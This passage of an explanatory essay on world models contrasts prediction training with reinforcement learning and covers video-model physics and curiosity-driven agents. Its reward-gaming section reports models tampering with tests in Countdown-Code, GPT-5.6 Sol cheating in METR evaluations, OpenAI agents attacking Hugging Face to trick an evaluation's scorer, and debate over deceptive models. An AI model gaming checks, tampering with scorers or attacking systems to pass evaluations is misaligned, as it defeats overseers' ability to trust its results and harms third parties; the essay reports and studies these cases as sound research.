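A more concrete test used gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of this force, then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state, the program found Newton's formula all five times, so the task was feasible.

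The same paper suggests why a model can predict well yet miss so much about the world. Networks trained on moves in the board game Othello almost always predicted legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to output the whole board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Predicting legal moves didn't require the network to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

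### Did the test erase what it was looking for?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network frozen and fitted only a linear readout of the force. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had computed much of what the readout needed.

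Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning on these data weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. This is a serious objection to part of the original study, but narrow data can't be the whole explanation, because the five strange formulas came from a network that Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems with varied star masses. In addition, a linear readout shows only that information about force is present, not that the network uses it for prediction.

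Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network learned from prediction. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted badly, frozen readouts reached a correlation of about 0.2, while full fine-tuning reached 0.71. The network presumably learned the answer during fine-tuning.

Another explanation, from Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) in *From Kepler to Newton*, is that the network may have learned an accurate model that isn't Newton's. They trained transformers on simplified orbits and varied how many past positions each one received. With 100 positions, linear readouts recovered the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse parameters less well.

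The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who picked the model with the lowest error would therefore have picked the Keplerian one. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, a network that continued the old ellipse would be wrong immediately, whereas one that computed forces could adapt if it received the new mass. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to cope better with such changes, but they call this speculation.

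They also found a problem with the original input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. By the end it had learned only a rough map of the bins, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

The orbit study still shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning Newtonian mechanics in a form that transfers to new tasks. It doesn't rule out that a model could learn this from prediction, since changes to the input and the context were enough to make the forces readable.

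### Do video models learn physical laws?

The best-known early study of this question in video is *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2025, first released in 2024), by Kang, Yue and colleagues. They trained video generators on a two-dimensional simulation of simple shapes moving and colliding. The generators predicted familiar situations almost perfectly and improved on new combinations of familiar elements as training scaled up, but they failed outside the range of the training data.

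*Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists the velocity errors below for the largest of three networks trained on this simulation.

| Motion | Training videos | Error, familiar range | Error, unfamiliar range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30,000 | 0.0150 | 0.3783 |
| Uniform | 3 million | 0.0124 | 0.4270 |
| Collision | 30,000 | 0.0240 | 0.2700 |
| Collision | 3 million | 0.0153 | 0.1613 |

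Training on a hundred times more video did not reduce the prediction error for unfamiliar uniform motion, except in the smallest network, where it fell from 0.43 to 0.29. The error for unfamiliar collisions fell by about 40% but was still ten times the error for familiar ones.

Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Of the four properties they considered, colour had the most influence on which example counted as closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. A red square might therefore turn into a red ball if all the red objects in the training videos were balls.

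These were small networks trained on toy videos, and large generators trained on varied footage might do better. *The Flip Test* (2026) checks this with pairs of starting images that differ slightly but must lead to opposite outcomes. For example, one image might show a block that overhangs a ledge by slightly less than half its length, and the other might show the same block overhanging by slightly more than half, so that it should fall.

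All 11 models tested did worse than chance on simulated pairs. Cosmos3-Super, a flagship model for robotics and other physical tasks, scored 13.7%, and the general-purpose generator Wan2.2 scored 14.0%. Larger models and newer versions did hardly any better. A score can fall below chance if a model tends to give both images the same ending, because one of the two endings must then be wrong.

Each model had one attempt per image, a stricter test than the mazes, where Veo 3 had ten attempts. The result is also compatible with V-JEPA's larger errors on impossible events, since detecting that a ball has vanished doesn't require predicting which way a balanced object will tip.

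Other recent benchmarks show where the generated physics is wrong. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), models did well on flames and sunsets, but an object crushed by a hydraulic press partly recovered its shape. *VGI-Bench* (2026) describes a cup that stays put on a laptop lid as the lid tilts up. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models generally did worse when several physical laws applied in turn, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

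Even a correct video can be ambiguous evidence of understanding. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because the model has learned about falling or because the prompt mentioned falling.

### A ball that goes both ways

Some errors come from the training loss and would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. Consider one pixel on each side, with a value of 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it isn't. If the network predicts p for both pixels, its expected squared error is

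2 × [½(1 − p)² + ½p²],

which is lowest at p = ½, where it equals 0.5. A network that commits to the left has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. Training therefore favours a faint blur in both places, although no real frame looks like that.

Latent predictors have the same problem, as in the earlier example of a moving ball that a JEPA predicts will stand still.

The usual remedy is a stochastic model, which predicts one possible future for each random latent it draws. *Visual Dynamics* (2018) used a variational autoencoder to do this for moving shapes. The distribution of sampled movements was very close to the true one, and the samples reproduced the correlation between the triangle's movement and the circle's.

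*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) added a random latent variable to a JEPA that predicts hidden parts of images. The resulting model produced varied completions, and its uncertainty tended to be higher where its errors were larger. Its representations were at least as good as those of the version without randomness.

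Stochastic models largely solve the blurring problem. But a sharp sample can still be wrong, and diffusion models such as Wan2.2 already generate videos by sampling.

### Predicting from predictions

To look 100 steps ahead, a world model usually has to use its own prediction as the input for the next one. Suppose each step adds a new error e and multiplies the existing error by a factor a:

Eₖ = aEₖ₋₁ + e.

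With e = 0.01 and a = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. After 100 steps, it reaches 1 if a = 1 and about 1,378 if a = 1.1. Errors grow when balls collide, because a small difference in where two balls touch changes the directions they move in afterwards.

In the orbit experiment, the transformer's mean squared error was about 2,000 times higher 100 steps ahead than one step ahead. The 100-step error was still only about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved. Compounding error therefore limits how far ahead a model's predictions are useful, but that limit can be distant for a regular system.

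Training can also make a model less sensitive to its own errors. Some of Liu and colleagues' networks were trained only on exact positions, and their errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding moderate noise to the past positions during training greatly reduced this error growth, because the networks learned to predict well from slightly wrong input.

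In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) tested whether generating all the frames together avoids the problem, using videos of identical balls bouncing in a box. To separate bad physics from accumulated drift, they took the generated positions from five frames earlier, ran the true simulation forward from there and measured how far the generated video differed from it.

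With one ball, both ways of generating the video worked equally well at every length. With five balls, the model that generated all the frames together got worse as the chain of collisions grew, while the one that generated them in order stayed almost as accurate. Sometimes a ball passed through another, or two balls merged. The outcome of one collision determines the next, so the model has to compute them in order.

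Diffusion models repeatedly remove noise from the whole video, but using more than about 50 of these steps gave no consistent benefit. Diaz Chao and colleagues prove that if the first frames fully determine the future, a perfect denoiser can recover it in one step, so extra steps can't supply the missing sequential computation. Adding layers helped, up to about 30, and helped more than making the layers wider. Scale can therefore reduce this problem, but that depends on whether the extra computation goes into more layers, wider layers or more denoising steps.

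### Can watching reveal causes?

Suppose the engineer who drives the wheeled robot around the flat always switches on the hall light just before opening the kitchen door. A network trained on the log will correctly predict that the door opens after the light comes on:

P(door opens | light on) = 1.

Now someone gives the robot control of the light. If it switches the light on by itself, the door stays shut:

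P(door opens | do(light on)) = 0,

where "do" means that something sets the light from outside, regardless of what usually causes it to come on. The log is equally compatible with a light that opens the door and with an engineer who does both, so more of the same footage can't settle the matter.

A video doesn't always show how heavy an object is, because a heavy ball and a light one can roll across a floor in exactly the same way. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) notes that momentum and kinetic energy can be impossible to determine from a video for this kind of reason. A robot could find out which ball was heavier by giving both the same push.

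One reply is to train on recordings that include actions. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 200 works on world models and concluded that some models can already replace traditional simulators for interaction and control in specific settings, but they found gaps in physical accuracy and in long predictions. A second survey, *World Models* (2026), treats as an open question whether passive video is enough or a model has to intervene in its environment.

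Recorded actions don't automatically reveal causes either. If the engineer stops the robot whenever she hears someone coming, the log will show people appearing just after the robot brakes. A model without audio input may learn that braking makes people appear, and a planner using that model could then avoid braking to keep the hall empty. Choosing some actions at random would break this link, but that might be unsafe in a hall full of people.

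## Which failures of reward does training on prediction avoid?

Better data will usually correct a model that has wrongly learned that braking makes people appear. But more training on a wrong reward can make behaviour worse, because it reinforces whatever earns a high reward.

### How a wrong reward changes behaviour

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the system takes an action a and receives a reward R. Training then changes each weight θ by

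Δθ ∝ R × ∂ ln π(a) / ∂θ,

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The second factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on what the designers had in mind, so a high reward reinforces an exploit as strongly as a proper solution.

Suppose a policy can either solve a programming task or tamper with the test that checks its work. Solving passes the test 60% of the time, and tampering always passes it. If p is the probability of tampering and one weight sets its log-odds, the expected reward rises with that weight at a rate of

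p(1 − p)(1 − 0.6).

At p = 0.01 the rate is about 0.004, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.1, about 25 times higher. An exploit can therefore spread slowly at first and then very quickly. If p is exactly 0, the rate is 0 too, because training can't reinforce behavior the policy never produces.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example, a boat trained to play the video game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish a race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The wheeled robot's +1 for docking at its charger has a similar flaw, because the robot could keep backing off and docking again to collect more reward.

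A small error in the reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes an agent that has to pass through an unpleasant state to reach a goal. If the unpleasant state is worth −1, the goal is worth 20, and the other 98 steps of a 100-step round trip are worth 0, the agent averages (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step. If the designers instead give the unpleasant state a reward of +1 because it leads to the goal, a round trip earns (20 + 1)/100 = 0.21 per step on this written reward, while staying in the unpleasant state earns 1 per step. Training therefore produces an agent that stays there, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible.

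Learning the reward from people's choices doesn't rule out this mistake, because people also prefer behaviour that is merely on the way to something good. Van Roy gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. A policy trained on a reward learned from human choices got stuck at the top of the ladder.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied how the problem changes as systems become more capable. The researchers wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated environments, covering traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

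In one traffic case, the designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a busy motorway, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the slip road so that the cars on the motorway don't have to slow down. This raises average speed, but it also raises average journey time because the stopped car is stuck. A wrong reward isn't always this harmful, since in four of the nine cases the true reward didn't fall. But most of the nine rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, so designers can't rely on a strong correlation to prevent harm.

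### Reward gaming in current models

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment that shows where such behaviour can come from. A language model has to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. The training reward depends on passing the test, while a separate check, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

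When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model before training them with the reward. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the set. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Under reward training, several soon began to cheat often, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Some models lost the ability to solve puzzles properly as cheating became more common. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, so fine-tuning on a few cheats doesn't lead every model to cheat under reward training.

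This fits the formula above, in which reward can only amplify a cheat that the policy sometimes tries. It also complicates the safety claim for prediction, because fine-tuning on written solutions trains the network to predict recorded text. Cheating was very rare after this training alone, but the network had copied the tendency from the data, and the reward then amplified it.

Much larger models also game their scores. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR estimates how long a task can be, in working time for a skilled person, before the model fails half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how cheating was counted. It was about 11 hours if cheats counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if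 they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how much a model cheats.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text-based games that contain deliberate loopholes. Most of the models exploited the loopholes more often as the games got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced this but didn't stop it.

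In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the agents' behaviour. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

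The evaluations by METR and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and the Hugging Face investigation all concern already trained models, so they don't prove that a particular reward taught the cheating. But if cheating sometimes scored well during training, the updates would have reinforced this kind of attention to the scorer.

### The answer is already on the recording

When the wheeled robot's network trains on last week's log, it has no scorer to trick in this way, because its weights affect its guesses but not the recording. Steven Byrnes makes this argument in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, where he calls such training "postdiction" because the network guesses something that has already happened. For example, when GPT-3 was learning to guess the next word of a text, somebody had probably written that word years earlier. Because the answer is fixed before the network guesses,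 the network can lower its loss by guessing better but not by changing the world.

The first condition for the argument to hold is that the dataset is fixed. The engineer's log is fixed, but the data from a robot that drives itself while it learns is not, because the robot's movements affect which images it receives next.

The network's outputs must also not influence its future training data. Byrnes imagines people who watch a model's predictions of share prices and buy whenever it predicts a rise. Their purchases push prices up, so predictions of a rise tend to come true, while predictions of a fall often fail. As the model trains on the new prices, it gradually stops predicting falls. Each price is already fixed when the model trains on it, but the model helped to produce it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the term "steering" for lowering the loss by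 changing the data. Steering is impossible if the data don't depend on the model.

Finally, models must not be selected by the effects of their outputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates why with a simple task. A model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

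Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing 0 for both gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Guessing just over 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. A model can therefore lower its total error in the long run by making a worse guess for the first number.

Ordinary gradient descent produced the intended guesses, because each update treats the current numbers as given. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained several models in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. This often favoured models that made the bad guess, even though the loss was the same. With a fixed recording, the same kind of selection would not cause this problem, because no guess could make the later data easier to predict. But if a company trains ten predictors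 on recordings and keeps the one whose users click most, it has selected for effects on users.

Byrnes also prefers backpropagation to trial and error. Suppose a network's calculations happened to disturb the computer's memory and change the stored answer in a way that lowered the measured loss. Trial and error would keep the weights that caused this. Backpropagation computes its update only from the intended calculation from weights to guess, so it wouldn't systematically strengthen the disturbance.

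### Could unwanted goals appear anyway?

The recorded-target argument is about what training favours, but a network might also acquire behaviour that training doesn't favour. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, makes this objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. He worries about deceptive models, which perform well in training but have other goals. He thinks training may arrive at such a model mainly because the model is simple, even if deception does nothing to lower the loss.

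Byrnes replies that predicting recorded data doesn't require planning in the real world, so a model that can't plan should be simpler and score just as well. Hubinger thinks the ability to plan could require little beyond the skills that a good predictor needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) also leaves open the possibility that goals arise in networks trained only on prediction. Its example is language models, which partly learn to imitate people who have goals.

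This dispute is hard to settle without a better understanding of what large networks compute. Hubinger's objection seems weaker for a small network that predicts bumper readings than for one that has learned to model people and their plans. In either case, training on a fixed recording removes one incentive to influence the world but doesn't guarantee that the network won't try.

### Why exaggeration doesn't pay

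Even with a fixed answer, a badly chosen loss could favour exaggerated predictions. Proper scoring rules prevent this. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace them to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. A score S, where lower is better, is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every prediction P and every true distribution Q, where S(P, Q) is the expected score of predicting P when the truth is Q. It is strictly proper if only the prediction P = Q achieves the lowest expected score.

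Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and a model gives it probability p. The expected squared error, known as the Brier score, is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If an event happens 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while one that gives it a probability of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.30. Hedging too much also raises the error, to 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5.

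Some plausible scores don't work like this. One is the linear score, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. *Forecasting* (2020) lists it as a rule that is still in common use but isn't proper. Here it averages 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.58 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.70 for a prediction of 1. Training to maximize this score would push the model towards false certainty.

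The logarithmic score, −ln p for the outcome that occurred, is also strictly proper. Minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method of choosing the model that makes the data most probable. Language models train on this score to predict the next word.

A proper score guarantees only that the true probabilities score best on average. Real models are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data. Suppose the robot's bumper makes contact in 5% of time steps. Model A always gives contact a probability of 0.1%, and model B always gives it 15%.

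| Expected score (lower is better) | Model A (0.1%) | Model B (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Logarithmic | 0.346 | 0.249 |

Model A, which gives contact a probability close to zero, does better on squared error. Model B does better on the logarithmic score, because that score heavily penalises a very low probability for something that then happens. B is probably the safer model for a robot that shares a flat with people, but the designers have to make that choice because the data can't determine it.

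### Is a wrong loss as bad as a wrong reward?

Without a reward, people still specify the loss, the weight of each channel and the data, and they can get any of these wrong.

Wrong channel weights are usually less harmful than wrong reward weights. If the robot's network could fully minimize both its camera and touch errors, it would learn the same predictions whatever positive weights the two channels had. The weights matter in practice because the network's capacity is limited, which is why it learned to predict the shadows on the wall rather than the four-pixel ball. More capacity reduces the need for such tradeoffs.

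Reward weights stay important however capable the agent is. A traffic controller may be able to shorten journeys only by changing lanes more often, and the weights then determine whether it accepts longer journeys or more lane changes. In one case that Pan and colleagues tested, setting the penalty on lane changes too low was enough to lower the true reward.

Errors in the training data are more worrying, because a more capable network will reproduce them more faithfully. In *Countdown-Code*, the mistake was to keep every solution that passed the test, including some that cheated. A network that fitted those solutions perfectly would have cheated about 1.2% of the time, with no reward involved. Such errors can become unwanted behaviour once people use a network's predictions as answers or actions.

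Byrnes considers a predictor that has learned a faulty internal test for choosing between guesses. It would guess badly in unfamiliar situations until training corrected it, and he calls this "a capability problem, not a safety problem". That seems right as long as the system only predicts, but training can't correct errors that the loss doesn't count, or any errors after the designers freeze the weights. Poor features can also do damage once a machine relies on them.

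A robot whose representation leaves out a wine glass on the floor may knock it over by accident, and a better encoder would help. But if its designers reward it only for crossing the room quickly, it may represent the glass well and still knock it over because going around takes longer, and a better encoder would not help with that.

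## What happens when an agent acts on its own prediction error?

The designers of the robot that knocks over the wine glass could stop rewarding it for speed and have it use its own prediction error to choose where to go. They would still need a rule for turning errors into movements, and different rules lead to very different behaviour.

### Three rules in one small world

Suppose the robot can visit a dark cupboard, a screen of random noise or a small maze. Let e be its mean squared prediction error per pixel on a visit.

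- The cupboard is always black, so e = 0.
- Each pixel on the screen is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best guess is 0.5, so e = 0.25, and practice doesn't lower it.
- In the maze, e starts at 0.20 and falls by 10% with each visit.

The table gives the average score for a visit under three rules.

| Rule | Cupboard | Screen | Maze, 1st visit | Maze, 21st visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise error (−e) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.024 |
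| Maximise error (e) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| Seek a fall in error | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.0024 |

A robot that minimises its error stays in the cupboard, where its error is near 0 from the start. It could also get its error near 0 in the maze, but only after practice. A robot that maximises its error watches the screen forever. Only the robot that seeks a fall in error, known as learning progress, goes to the maze. Its error there starts at 0.20, so its scores can't add up to more than that, and once it knows the maze it has no reason to go anywhere.

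Designers can train a policy with any of these rules by replacing the reward in the previous section's policy update with the rule's score. Each rule therefore turns prediction error into an intrinsic reward. The argument about recorded targets no longer applies, because the robot's movements now affect its error.

An intrinsic reward can also be misspecified. If designers want a robot to learn a good model of the flat but reward it for large prediction errors, it can score highly by watching a television that shows random images, while learning nothing about the flat. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as a reward-hacking policy.

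### The noisy television

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) credits him with proposing the first solution to the noise problem, which was to reward errors that shrink over time.

In the best-known large test, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with no extrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward was the agent's error in predicting features of the next image. Agents using features learned by inverse dynamics scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. One agent reached 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew long enough to break the emulator.

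These agents learned to survive partly because losing a life sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers make games that keep showing players new things as they progress. The good scores therefore depend on the games as well as the rule, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the agents could do worse than random play.

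The agents didn't get trapped in front of noise in the games, so the team built a test for this in a maze of nine rooms, with an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the far room. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents with curiosity added typically learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The effect was milder than in the thought experiment behind the test, in which the agent never leaves the screen.

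Inverse-dynamics features tend to represent what the agent controls. Here the agent controlled when the channel changed, so the features were likely to represent the television.

### Can an agent ignore what it can't learn?

To reward only learnable errors, an agent has to estimate how much of its error will remain after training. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from a broader reward, the total fall in error over everything the agent has visited so far. Calculating this after every update would require rerunning the model on the agent's whole history.

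Fortunately, most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up without discounting. If the error on one image goes from 0.20 to 0.18 to 0.162, the two falls add up to 0.20 − 0.162, and the middle value disappears. Over a whole run, each visit contributes its error at the time minus its error at the end of training. This gives the reward

r = e − b,

where b is the error that will remain. Nobody knows b in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it.

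Setting b = 0 gives the rule that maximises error. Setting b to the error just after the next update gives one-step learning progress. With a perfect critic, b is 0.25 for the noise screen and the agent earns nothing there, while it earns 0.20 instead of 0.02 on its first visit to the maze.

The experiment uses a world that closely resembles the small one above, but without a dark room. In one half of a 30 by 30 grid, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels. In the other half, the pixels are random on every visit. The table gives the model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

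| How the agent explores | Final error |
|---|---|
| Maximising error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Moving at random | 2.35 |
| Error minus learned baseline | 1.86 |
| Error minus true baseline | 1.74 |

Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent that maximised its error therefore learned almost nothing about the learnable half.

One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, which is more surprising. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise, since each reward depends on a single image. Measuring the error before and after an update on the same image probably adds to the problem. If a random pixel reads 1 and an update moves the guess from 0.5 to 0.6, the error on that reading falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although the next reading is as unpredictable as before. The critic avoids much of this problem by averaging over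 many visits, and its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps.

Random movement is a strong baseline on an open grid, where an agent easily wanders into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang haven't tested their method on camera images or in larger environments. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also rewards learning progress, or improvement in the model, instead of prediction error.

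An agent rewarded for learning progress could be led astray even if it measured that progress perfectly. It would keep getting reward from a screen that showed an endless series of new, learnable puzzles, whether or not the puzzles had anything to do with the flat. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a similar trap, a television that shows an infinite set of new images and could hold the attention of even an agent that isn't distracted by random flicker.

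### Curious robot arms

*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to simulated robot arms. Its system, DySCOVER, has an autoencoder for camera images and a world model that predicts the next latents. The policy receives only intrinsic reward, with one part for images that are hard to reconstruct and one for movements whose results are hard to predict.

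After 10 million steps, the team measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed 3,000 new images of the arm. Rewarding reconstruction error alone gave a mean squared error of 3.24 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.08 × 10⁻⁴ for random movement. Adding the world model's raw error to the reward lowered the reconstruction error to 3.02 × 10⁻⁴ but encouraged large, jerky movements, because large movements change the latents a lot, which usually makes them harder to predict.

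The team then replaced the raw error with

max(0, ln(e / b)),

where b is now the error that a slowly updated network expects for that situation and action. A movement that is always hard to predict earns nothing, while an error twice the expected size earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The arm moved more smoothly, and the reconstruction error fell to 2.77 × 10⁻⁴, 14.5% below the result for visual curiosity alone.

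When Zarifis and colleagues put objects in the scene, the arm with the adjusted reward also disturbed them more. The largest displacement averaged 17.9 cm per training cycle, against 12.2 cm with visual curiosity alone. Nobody had told the arm to push anything, but the objects' movements gave the autoencoder useful data, and its error on the objects fell by 17%. A robot with this reward might knock over a wine glass in a real flat because it can't yet predict what will happen.

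The study supports the claim that prediction error can help an agent decide which data to gather. It provides less evidence about whether the resulting representations are useful, because the main measure is reconstruction error. The team leaves tests on manipulation and planning to future work.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

Far fewer engineers train agents to minimise prediction error than to maximise it, but some theories of the brain describe animals as minimising it. Critics reply that such an animal could sit in a dark room, where little would surprise it, until it starved.

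At least one recent agent does something close to acting on its own prediction error. In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, Pae (2026) placed an agent in three connected zones that were identical except for the noise in its observations (0.6, 0.3 and 0.05). The agent received no extrinsic reward. After a warm-up period, training penalized its policy for one-step prediction error. The agent first wandered through all three zones but ended up almost exclusively in the quietest one.

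Pae wanted this outcome as a stable starting point for studying the agent's internal state, but it also illustrates the objection well. Penalizing prediction error gave the agent a preference even though it received no extrinsic reward.

The standard reply comes from Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a paper written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Karl Friston, the physicist, developed the free-energy principle, which holds that living things act and perceive so as to keep surprise low. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to calculate. The surprise of an observation o is

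−ln p(o | m),

where m is the creature's model. Friston's reply is that a dark room can have very predictable input and still be surprising to a creature whose model expects food and movement. If the model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, the surprise is about 4.6 nats at every step, however constant the darkness is. An animal adapted to caves has a different model and may be quite comfortable there.

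This reply works only if the expectation stays fixed as the agent learns. Suppose the model estimates probabilities by counting and has recorded darkness in 1 of 100 earlier steps. After 100 steps in the dark room, its estimated probability of darkness is 101/200, and the surprise has fallen from 4.6 to about 0.68. Pae's agent had no fixed expectation of food or movement, so staying in the quiet zone violated no such expectation.

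Defenders accept that some expectations have to be built in. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration as an example of a prior belief that natural selection could supply. In everyday language, such a fixed expectation is closer to a goal than to a prediction. Continuing to expect water can make a thirsty animal go and find some, even though it doesn't make the animal a better predictor.

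### Who chooses the expectations?

Chris Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, argues that the reply makes the theory nearly empty. If the model can contain any expectations at all, almost any behaviour counts as reducing surprise. If it can't contain substantial expectations, the theory predicts that an agent will find a dark room and stay there.

In his example, four camera robots at a football stadium all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the image. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob more sharply, and another does nothing because it expects blobs. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, which has the kind of texture it expects. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four robots follow the same rule, so the rule can't explain why they behave differently.

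Friston answers that evolution, or a designer of camera robots, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher Andy Clark objects that this assumes a job and a period over which to judge the robots. Many different animals live in the same woodland, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one to be the best. Friston and colleagues leave the disagreement unresolved.

In living things, the missing expectations could plausibly come from natural selection. A robot has no evolutionary history, so somebody has to choose its expectations or a procedure that produces them.

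The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related objection. On some versions of the theory, a person reaches for a slice of pizza because the brain predicts that the hand is already reaching, and the body then makes the prediction true. But something has to produce that prediction, and it would be a miraculous coincidence if such false predictions were mostly about pleasant or useful things. Schwarz concludes that the theory needs an independent source of goals or desires.

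### Information plus preference

Active inference, the version of the theory that covers action, makes this source explicit. The agent has a distribution p*(o) over the observations it prefers, and compares plans by their expected free energy, G. In its most common form, the best plan a has the largest value of

−G(a) = I(a) + E[ln p*(o)].

I(a) is the information gain, or how much the plan is expected to reduce uncertainty about hidden facts, such as the layout of the maze. The second term is the expected log preference, which is high if the plan will probably lead to preferred observations.

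Suppose the robot's preference distribution gives the maze a probability of 0.90, the screen 0.09 and the dark cupboard 0.01. A visit to the maze provides 0.5 nats of information. The other two provide none, because random pixels reveal nothing about anything else. The values are then

- maze: 0.5 + ln 0.90 ≈ 0.39;
- screen: 0 + ln 0.09 ≈ −2.41;
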